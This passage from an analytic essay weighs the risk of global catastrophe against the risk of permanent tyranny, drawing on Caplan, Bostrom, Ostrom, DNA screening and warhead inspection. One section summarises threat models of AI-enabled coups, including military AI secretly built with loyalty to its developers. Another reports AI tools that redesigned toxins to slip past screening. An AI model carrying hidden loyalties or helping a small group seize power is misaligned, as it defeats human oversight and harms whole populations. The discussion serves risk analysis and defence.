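The economist Bryan Caplan examines this danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). A totalitarian regime tries to control almost every area of life, while an ordinary dictatorship leaves much of private life alone. The worst totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler ruled for 12 years, and the Soviet and Chinese governments killed far fewer of their own people after Stalin died in 1953 and Mao in 1976. Caplan thinks most of the evidence suggests that the world was lucky, rather than that such regimes are bound to be short-lived.

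| What ended or softened a tyranny | Example | What a world authority with full surveillance could do |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat abroad | Germany in 1945, Cambodia in 1979 | Leave no foreign army to defeat it |
| Succession | Khrushchev after Stalin, Deng after Mao | Screen everyone who might become leader |
| Defecting elites | Soviet commanders who refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991 | Watch officers constantly, or replace soldiers with machines |
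| Revolt | East Germany in 1989 | Arrest organisers before a crowd gathers |
| Foreign example | Soviet officials who saw life in the West | Leave no freer country to compare with |

Caplan thinks foreign example was probably the most important reason new leaders softened their regimes. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. Hardship alone did not bring these governments down. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

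A regime can protect its officials' faith by cutting off foreign contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it cannot borrow new ideas, and it may fall so far behind that other countries can remove it at little risk. A world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no rivals. Caplan thinks that a world divided among a few totalitarian states would also be more stable than the twentieth century was, since officials in each would see only countries as miserable as their own.

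Surveillance might help rulers less than expected. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million people, yet the ruling party lost power within months of the first mass protests in 1989. The Soviet Union did not send troops to save it, and local officials decided not to shoot protesters. Caplan thinks the real threat to a totalitarian regime is secret sceptics inside the ruling party, and that better cameras would do little to expose them. He worries more about brain scans that reveal doubts, drugs or genetic selection that make people docile, and longer lives for dictators, which would postpone the succession problem.

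A world government would face no foreign army or freer country, but its own officials could still turn against one another. The Soviet Union broke into 15 countries in 1991 without a foreign invasion. A region that broke away from a world state could become the foreign example that Caplan considers so important. Permanent tyranny would therefore require a way to keep every later generation of officials loyal, which no regime has yet found.

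### A single point of failure

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years. His estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if it decreases to one. With cheap genetic screening for personality, he puts the chance at 3 per cent if parents can use it freely and 10 per cent if governments regulate it extensively.

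These figures imply that he thinks a single world state is fairly unlikely. If w is the chance of one, and every other outcome carries a risk of at least 0.1 per cent, then

25w + 0.1(1 − w) ≤ 5,

so w is at most about 20 per cent. Caplan admits that his numbers involve guesswork, and history offers very few cases to check them against. He counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one.

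The practical claim rests on the 250-fold difference between 0.1 and 25 per cent. In a 2008 post on the economics site Econlib, Caplan warned that using world government to prevent global catastrophes could lead to something worse. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, raises the same concern about international monitoring and enforcement, but does not consider such an outcome particularly likely. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's separate states do. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but that no outside world would remain to help if it decayed.

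In his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom himself warns that global governance could create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured the world government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. An intolerant majority could also use surveillance to impose its views on everyone. Even a surveillance system built for emergencies and left switched off would carry some risk of what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler could switch it on.

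A simple model shows how much it matters whether a country can recover from tyranny. Suppose that each year a free government has a 0.2 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 2 per cent chance of ending. In the long run the country spends 0.2/(0.2 + 2), or about 9 per cent, of its time under tyranny. If tyranny can never end, the same yearly risk produces an 18 per cent chance of permanent tyranny within a century and a 63 per cent chance within 500 years.

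Bostrom replies that building a surveillance system need not increase the risk of tyranny. A careful project in calm times could pre-empt a more dangerous one that frightened leaders would otherwise start in a crisis. This is plausible, but only if the leaders in power during the crisis keep the original safeguards.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Most claims about technology and lasting tyranny concern the future, but Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide some present-day evidence in *AI-tocracy*. They tested whether facial recognition helps Chinese officials suppress unrest, and whether the officials' purchases help the firms that make the technology.

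They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in a global database of news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts with the police and other security agencies. After unrest, local security agencies bought more facial-recognition technology, mostly in the following three months. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

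Comparing places that have a lot of facial recognition with places that have little would not show whether it works, because officials buy it where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects how many people protest but which the police do not control. In simplified form, they estimated

unrest = a + b × weather + c × weather × AI + other factors,

where "weather" measures how favourable conditions were for unrest, and "AI" is the amount of facial recognition that local security agencies had already bought. If c is negative, the same weather leads to less unrest where the police have more AI.

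The study found this difference, but not for AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, so the result probably does not just reflect wealthier or more modern local governments. The firms also benefited. Within two years of a first security contract from an area with high unrest, they were producing 48.6 per cent more software, including commercial products, and were about three times as likely to start exporting. A government's demand for political control can therefore fund the development of better tools for control.

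The study's data may be incomplete, because officials who suppress protests may also suppress news of them. Beraja and colleagues answer that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. They also say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Their results are good evidence that facial recognition makes revolt harder, but not that it makes a government permanent, especially if Caplan is right that doubters within the ruling party are a greater threat than crowds.

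### Taking power with fewer people

AI could also remove the need for the officials and soldiers who sometimes defect. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems could do those people's work, a very small group might be able to seize power. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with systems that obeyed only him. The developers of a military system could secretly build in loyalty to themselves. One company or agency could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

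Caplan thought it highly implausible that a country could take over the world through a technological breakthrough, because others would copy the technology too soon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives a reason to doubt this. They think AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. At that speed, a country one year ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to ten years or more at the normal pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think governments should prepare now for dangers that include a takeover by whoever controls the most advanced AI.

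Evidence supports some steps in this reasoning. The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and the amount needed for a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. Soviet commanders refused orders during the 1991 coup, which shows that soldiers' consent can decide whether a coup succeeds. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police agencies with more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs, a small example of technology replacing people in security work. But no one has used AI to replace an army and seize a country, so that step is still only an argument, as is the prediction of a century of progress in a decade.

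To prevent such a takeover, MacAskill and Moorhouse would spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries and give many parties access to the best AI. This could conflict with preventing catastrophe because, in the yearly model of risk, wider access to a dangerous technology increases N, the number of people able to misuse it.

### Values that people would never discover

Even a kind world government could do serious harm if it lasted forever. In 1700 most governments accepted slavery, gave women no vote and punished people for their religion. If a well-meaning world authority had made the best opinions of 1700 permanent, its subjects would have missed the later improvements without knowing it. People today probably hold some views that their descendants will consider terrible, and nobody can be sure which. Emerging values are especially vulnerable because they have not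 yet entered the institutions that a permanent government would preserve.

People learn about values partly by trying them. For this to happen, people must be free to disagree with the majority, a community must adopt their idea, and others must be able to see the result and copy it. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and campaigners elsewhere could point out that the country had come to no harm. Caplan similarly argues that policies are easier to judge when governments try different ones at the same time. A world authority could forbid such experiments, and surveillance could discourage people from proposing them.

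Advanced AI could make the loss last longer. In 2022 Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI systems could store a detailed description of a regime's goals, correct any copying errors and carry out those goals for millions of years. Human institutions usually change because new leaders differ from the founders. AI systems that lasted indefinitely and kept the same goals would remove the problem of succession, which Caplan considers the key to a regime's survival. This too is an argument rather than a finding, because no existing system comes close to demonstrating it.

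Some permanence may be worth having. Since 1949 Germany's constitution has forbidden any amendment that would abandon its commitment to human dignity, and few people would want a future parliament to be free to restore slavery. The danger depends on how much an authority makes permanent. A permanent ideology would settle most moral questions, so it is more dangerous than a permanent ban on one type of weapon, which leaves almost every other moral question open.

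A uniform culture can also lock in bad values without a tyrant. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, although no law required it and a seventeenth-century ban failed. Parents believed a girl with unbound feet would not find a good husband, so no family wanted to stop alone. The political scientist Gerry Mackie explained in 1996 how the practice collapsed within about a generation. Reformers told people that women in other countries did not bind their feet, and families joined associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

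People in a single world culture would have no other society to compare theirs with. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "desired dystopia" for a terrible future that most people would want because an ideology had shaped their choices. Cultural change is therefore not automatically safer than central control. A norm against making lethal pathogens carries little risk of this kind, but a campaign to give everyone the same outlook on life could leave nobody able to see that outlook's flaws.

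### When control is worth the risk

The choice between the danger of catastrophe and the danger of tyranny can be written as an inequality. Control is worth having only if

fall in catastrophe risk × badness of catastrophe > added risk of permanent tyranny × badness of permanent tyranny.

Suppose control reduces the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 4 per cent and raises the risk of permanent tyranny by 3 percentage points. The reduction in the first risk is twice the increase in the second, so the benefit and the harm are equal if permanent tyranny is exactly twice as bad as the catastrophe. If it is worse than that, people are better off without the control. These probabilities are only an illustration, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

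| Added risk of tyranny, in percentage points | Control breaks even if tyranny is |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 times as bad as catastrophe |
| 3 | twice as bad |
| 6 | equally bad |
| 12 | half as bad |

The comparison also depends on which catastrophe people have in mind. Civilisation could recover from an event that killed 15 per cent of humanity, which is Bostrom's threshold, but every later generation would suffer under a permanent tyranny. Many people would consider the tyranny far more than twice as bad. Extinction is harder to compare with tyranny. Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse, but people would disagree if they think life under tyranny would usually still be worth living.

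On Caplan's figures, the risk of tyranny is 24.9 percentage points higher under a single world government than if the number of countries does not fall below today's. If tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, world government would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than that to be worthwhile, which is impossible if the risk is only 10 per cent to begin with.

The result can change if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, because catastrophe is then extremely likely by default. Suppose control would reduce the risk over the same period from 90 to 10 per cent in a vulnerable world, and would achieve nothing otherwise. Someone who gives the hypothesis a probability h then expects control to reduce the risk by 80h percentage points. On Caplan's figures, control does more good than harm only if h is above 31 per cent when catastrophe and tyranny are equally bad, or above 62 per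 cent when tyranny is twice as bad. Bostrom similarly writes that the strength of his argument for control is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

The inequality leaves out the ordinary harms of control, such as lost privacy, which people would suffer even if neither disaster happened. It also assumes that control works. Like Heilbroner's critics, Caplan points out that frightened people do not report bad news, and he adds that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Governments like Stalin's can mobilise huge resources against a danger they recognise, as his did to build a nuclear bomb, but they are less likely to notice a new danger in time.

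Full control has to be better than milder measures as well as better than nothing. Suppose licences and inspections would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent and add only 0.5 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. Full control would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by another 2 points but add another 2.5 points to the risk of tyranny. This would be worthwhile only if permanent tyranny were less than 0.8 times as bad as catastrophe.

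### Whether the argument licenses extreme measures

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to using calculations of this kind to make policy. They argue that the probabilities are mostly guesses, and that writing them as numbers makes them look more scientific than they are. The results can also justify almost anything if the stakes are large enough. They mention a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity stays on Earth. By that estimate, reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

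The inequality partly answers the objection. Permanent tyranny would also affect those 10^16 people, so counting them makes both sides larger and does not automatically favour control. But counting them also makes a war or mass detention that hurt only people alive today look trivial beside a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Cremer and Kemp's objection is strongest against measures like these, whose harms are temporary.

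Cremer and Kemp also fear that governments will use the threat of extinction as an excuse to take emergency powers, a reaction they call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also gave the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons because of the danger of a sudden nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. This is weak evidence that the powers made things worse, because governments may use more of them when a disaster is going badly for reasons the statistics don't capture.

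Cremer and Kemp describe surveillance and preventive policing as Bostrom's "preferred solution", and warn that these could lead to entrenched authoritarianism. His defenders rightly reply that he doesn't endorse such measures and discusses their dangers himself. But his paper, which appeared in a policy journal, lists among its policy implications that some inventions would require "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and that the system might have to be in place before the inventions exist. An official looking to justify such surveillance could quote that sentence and leave out his discussion of the dangers.

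The defence is also less convincing for some of Bostrom's earlier work. According to Cremer and Kemp, he has argued that countries should sometimes be ready to violate another country's sovereignty to stop an extremely dangerous technology. His example was nanobots able to destroy the biosphere, and he wrote that if no treaty controlled them, others would have to treat the mere decision to develop them as an act of aggression. Many people would accept force in that extreme case, but a government would have to decide whether a real technology was equally dangerous, and it might have other reasons to attack. Cremer and Kemp would put such decisions to citizens' assemblies and a wider public vote, because ordinary people would bear the consequences of a mistake.

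## Arrangements that join enforcement to shared norms

A government that consulted citizens' assemblies, as Cremer and Kemp propose, would still enforce the rules itself. In some communities, by contrast, the people who have to follow a rule also write it, watch one another and punish offenders. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many groups that had managed shared resources without government regulation or private ownership. Many readers of Garrett Hardin's essay had concluded that a shared pasture needs one or the other.

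Ostrom (1999) writes that field research does not support the usual advice to impose uniform rules for shared resources from the centre. Local users around the world have devised their own rules, sometimes with help from outside authorities. Other groups have continued to ruin the resources they share, so she wanted to know what the successful groups had in common.

### How users police a commons

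In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the common summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Neighbours could easily check whether someone had broken the rule, and the village official who enforced it kept half of any fine.

Ostrom compared long-lasting arrangements like this with failed ones, and in 1990 she listed eight principles that distinguished the two. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies relevant to the principles and split three of the principles in two. They also coded 77 cases, mostly forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. The table shows how many cases succeeded with and without each condition. The totals differ because few cases had information on every condition.

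| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Somebody monitors use | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
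| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties start low and rise | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Users can settle disputes cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| The government lets users organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Small groups work within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Monitoring worked best when the monitors answered to the users. Cox and colleagues describe two guarded forests in Nepal. In one, local households paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, users did not supervise them, and people were starting to take too much timber by the end of the study. Monitoring can also be a by-product of ordinary work. Farmers in one Peruvian irrigation system water one section of land at a time, so neighbours can see anyone who takes more than a fair share.

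Graduated sanctions are penalties that start low and rise for serious or repeated offences. A small first fine shows offenders that others are watching, without driving them out of the group or weakening their willingness to cooperate. The evidence for this principle is weaker, and some groups manage without it. Villagers in a district of western Zimbabwe, for example, preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus rather than impose penalties.

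The review shows correlations. Everyone who wrote it worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom had her research group. They coded each case from the original researchers' descriptions, and a researcher who believed in the principles may have looked harder for them in a successful village. Cause and effect can also run the other way. A study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards tended to be in worse condition, and concluded that villagers hired guards when their trees were already in bad condition. Still, studies with field evidence mostly supported the principles, and the only group that was critical on average was a set of nine theoretical studies.

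### Talk, fines and both

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this with a game about a shared resource. In the main version, each of eight players received 25 tokens a round and divided them between a private investment with a fixed return and a common one whose return per token fell as the group put more in. If the group put X tokens into the common investment, its gain compared with investing everything privately was

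18X − X²/4.

The gain is largest, at 324, when X is 36. But a player who adds a token keeps all of that token's return, while the whole group shares the resulting fall in returns. If all eight players consider only their own earnings, each puts in 8 tokens. X is then 64 and the gain is 128, about 40 per cent of the maximum.

| What players could do | Share of the maximum gain | Share left after fines and their cost |
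|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | |
| Talk once | 55% | |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | |
| Fine one another without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, and choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Players who could neither talk to nor fine each other did worse than the theory of self-interest predicted. Talk alone more than doubled the gain even though nobody could enforce a promise, so Hobbes was wrong about this game. Fines alone cost more than they achieved. Players had not agreed on a rule for the fines to enforce, and some fined others in what looked like revenge. Groups that talked and then chose to have fines came close to the maximum gain and rarely had to use them.

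Few groups took part in each version, and those that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with. However, a later experiment by Ostrom and other researchers supports the main result. Participants moved figures around a shared screen to collect tokens that stood for a natural resource. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that penalties did not increase the total harvest unless participants could also communicate.

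### From villages to strangers

Villagers who share a pasture know one another, expect to meet again, and depend on the resource they protect. But most people who could misuse a dangerous technology will never meet. In Ostrom's research, people who did not know one another and could not communicate overused shared resources, much as Hardin expected.

Her principle for larger systems is to let small groups govern themselves within bigger ones. A worldwide arrangement would rely heavily on this principle, but it has the weakest support in the review, with two favourable cases for every unfavourable one. A fishery can also survive some cheating long enough for its users to correct their rules. Even the success rate of 27 out of 28 would be terrible if each failure could kill billions of people.

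Graduated sanctions could still work for the steps that come before a disaster. A laboratory that broke a safety rule could receive a warning, then lose its funding and finally its licence. But these sanctions would be useless against someone who could cause a disaster by breaking the rules once.

In some industries, companies monitor one another, much as people in a village do. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant using teams that include staff from other plants. The companies knew that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, poor ratings can raise insurance costs, and a government regulator can close a plant whose managers ignore their peers. Safety improved greatly over the next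 two decades, although stricter regulation also contributed.

The American chemical industry tried a weaker version in its Responsible Care programme, which began in 1988 without outside inspections or penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that its members were reducing pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. The contrast suggests that competitors can maintain a shared norm if somebody can punish those who ignore it, but two industries are too few to prove this.

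### Technologies that favour defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in November 2023. He wants people to speed up technologies that make attacks harder without giving anyone power over others. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases, faster vaccines and more secure software. His proposal resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin cares more about keeping the defences decentralised, so that no central authority has to decide who is dangerous.

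Imperfect defences can work well together. Suppose each person infected with an engineered virus would infect six others. If ventilation, ultraviolet lamps and masks each halved transmission, each person would infect only 0.75 others on average, and the outbreak would die out. This assumes that the measures work independently and that the virus spreads through the air, and the same measures would not protect against a nuclear bomb.

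Some defences would make war more likely. A missile shield too weak to stop a full attack could still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a surprise strike. Its owner would then have less to fear from striking first, which is the danger in Bostrom's safe first strike scenario.

Protective technology also needs funding. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to make it as profitable as other technology. A company that cleans the air in a public building protects many people who never pay it, so private investors will fund too little of this protection.

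### Nielsen on the supply of safety

Companies provide safety when customers can quickly see the harm. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in 50 years. They do much worse when harm is slow or hidden, as with asbestos, or falls on people other than their customers, as with carbon dioxide.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen considers taxing dangerous AI systems for the harm they cause, but explains that the rate would be hard to set. The US government valued the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden. Officials would find it even harder to set a rate for an AI system whose dangers nobody had discovered.

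Fire safety is Nielsen's main example of protection that companies would not provide on their own. Builders use safer materials, inspectors enforce a code and alarms detect smoke, but nobody tries to invent a match that cannot burn down a house. Nielsen puts American spending on fire safety at more than 300 billion dollars in 2014, nearly 2 per cent of GDP, although the study he cites also counts losses from fires. People in a free country will evidently accept expensive rules for shared safety. But fires still kill about 3,000 Americans a year, and the system can tolerate these failures because a single fire rarely destroys a city.

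Safety also requires detecting danger. In 2023 Nielsen asked whether "provably beneficial surveillance" could detect catastrophic threats while protecting people's freedoms at least as well as they are protected today. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, including mathematical proofs where possible. In 2024 he added that monitoring institutions should be able to audit one another and have reasons to expose one another's abuses. Encryption would hide from them everything they did not need to know.

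Nielsen wrote in 2026 that such a system is not possible "with current understanding". His proposal is therefore a research goal, and governments cannot yet use it to replace Bostrom's freedom tags. But parts of the system already exist for monitoring for a single specific danger.

### Screening DNA orders

A biologist can send a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. According to Nielsen, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium do about 80 per cent of this work. They compare each order with a database of regulated pathogens and check who the customer is. If someone without permission orders a sequence too similar to a listed pathogen, the company refuses the order and informs the police.

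This monitoring covers only people who order DNA, rather than everyone, and a false alarm usually leads to a few questions and a late delivery. But membership of the consortium is voluntary, and a supplier that doesn't screen can make the others' screening much less effective. Companies with 80 per cent of the market would see 80 per cent of dangerous orders if attackers chose suppliers at random, but fewer if attackers knew which suppliers didn't screen and went to those instead.

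In 2024 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT reported a test of the screening system. With the FBI's knowledge, they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The team helped suppliers improve the software, which then caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Screening can therefore improve quickly when friendly testers find the gaps before an attacker does.

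Governments could close the largest gap by requiring every DNA supplier to screen orders. The United States moved towards this in 2024 with rules for buyers who receive federal research money, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace them. Machines that make DNA in customers' own laboratories would need similar checks.

Screening also gives suppliers a detailed view of their customers' research. SecureDNA, a non-profit project, has built a system that compares encrypted sequences without revealing harmless customers' orders to the screening service. Nielsen describes a proposal to keep encrypted records of all orders. If a new pathogen appeared, an independent authority could use a secret key, much like a search warrant, to check whether anyone had ordered it.

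### Inspecting a warhead without seeing inside it

When two governments agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, each wants proof that the other is handing over real ones, but neither wants to reveal how its own warheads work. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in which inspectors would send neutrons through two warheads, one that both sides accepted as genuine and one awaiting destruction, and count how many reached each detector behind them.

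The raw counts would reveal the warhead's design, so the owner secretly preloads each detector with the number needed to bring a genuine warhead's count up to a fixed total. If the true count at one detector would be 300 and the fixed total is 1,000, the owner loads 700. With a genuine warhead, every detector then shows about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing else. With a fake, some detectors show a different total.

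An owner could cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which warhead. An owner who cheats then has at most a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in each round and about a 0.1 per cent chance over ten rounds. Researchers have tested the principle on metal cubes. The method can check only the warheads a government presents, so inspectors would need other methods to find hidden ones.

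| Proposal | What institutions must do | What people must value | Danger it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive acceleration | Fund protection that private investors neglect | Inventors prefer protective work | Attacks by small groups, where a defence is possible |
| Nielsen's supply of safety | Tax harm, set safety codes and audit one another | The public accepts the cost and defends its privacy | Harm that builds up from ordinary behaviour |
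| DNA screening | Make nearly every supplier screen | Biologists accept checks and report gaps | Attacks that need a traceable ingredient |
| Warhead inspection | Let rivals inspect and respond to cheating | Governments want mutual restraint more than an advantage | War between states that fear a first strike |

### Safeguards on the people in control

Even narrow monitoring gives someone power, and one safeguard is to divide that power. Suppose five officials each hold part of the key to the encrypted DNA records. Each independently has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an improper request and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a proper one. If any three can open the records together, they would approve about 0.9 per cent of improper requests and block the same share of proper ones. If all five must agree, they would almost never approve an improper request, but they would block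 about 41 per cent of proper ones.

These figures assume that the officials decide independently. Five officials whom the same president can dismiss may offer little more protection than one.

In January 2025, Buterin described a last-resort way to divide power over AI. The most powerful computer chips would stop unless three international bodies approved their use every week. An approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't switch off a rival's chips while an ally's kept running.

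Such an approval expires automatically, whereas legislators can renew a law. Congress set part of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, including the section the NSA later used to collect telephone records in bulk. It renewed that section several times, ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the section lapse in 2020. The expiry dates achieved little until Edward Snowden's leaks gave the public the information it needed to object.

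Auditors need direct access to what they are auditing. In Britain, a minister and a judge must both approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants. Yet in 2023 a tribunal found that MI5 had broken the rules on storing people's data from late 2014 to 2019 and had not promptly told the people who approved its warrants, who had relied on MI5 to report its own failures.

DNA screening can't always be completely open, because a public list of the most dangerous sequences would help an attacker. But if the list is secret, outsiders cannot check whether it includes sequences used in harmless research that a government dislikes. A screening service could publish its software and error rates and let rival governments' experts inspect the list in confidence. Independent teams could also place test orders, as Esvelt's group did.

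Overseers need protection from the government they oversee. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found the NSA's bulk telephone records of little use, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed its three Democratic members. One partial remedy, based on Ostrom's idea of accountable monitors, may be to let groups such as biologists, patients and privacy organisations choose some of the overseers.

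The experts can be dangerous too. The FBI concluded in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Ivins, who had helped with the investigation, died before any trial, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, a programme meant to protect people from biological weapons gave him the skill and material to carry out the attacks.

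### One person with a cheap weapon

None of these arrangements would reliably stop a determined person who could make a weapon of mass destruction from everyday materials. In Bostrom's easy nukes scenario, there is no supplier to screen and no good defence against the explosion. Norms would also fail, because the attacker does not care what other people think. Nielsen accepts that such weapons may be possible. He calls a cheap and easy way to cause catastrophe a "recipe for ruin", and he calls the recipe "dominant" if it is extremely difficult to defend against in any circumstances. In an extreme case, he thinks the only protection is probably to suppress the research that leads to the recipe.

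The best reply is that many dangerous technologies will be less extreme than this, and that several weak safeguards together can stop most attacks that use them. Suppose an attacker must get past five independent safeguards, such as a supplier's screening, a colleague's suspicion and a vaccine, and each stops half of the attempts that reach it. About 3 per cent of attempts then succeed. In the yearly model, if 10,000 people can act and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying, the risk of catastrophe falls from 1 per cent a year to about 0.03 per cent.

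With 10 million people able to act, the same safeguards would leave a risk of about 27 per cent a year. The reply therefore depends on keeping the number of capable people small, or on having time to add better defences before their number grows. It is likely to be small at first. Nielsen points out that people usually discover dangerous weapons by deliberately searching for them with a deep understanding of nature. The first people able to find a recipe for ruin would probably be experts with colleagues, employers and funders who could persuade them to stop or refuse to pay for the work.

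This reply fails if someone publishes an easy method before anyone recognises the danger. The surveillance Bostrom describes might then save many lives, but only if governments had already built it.
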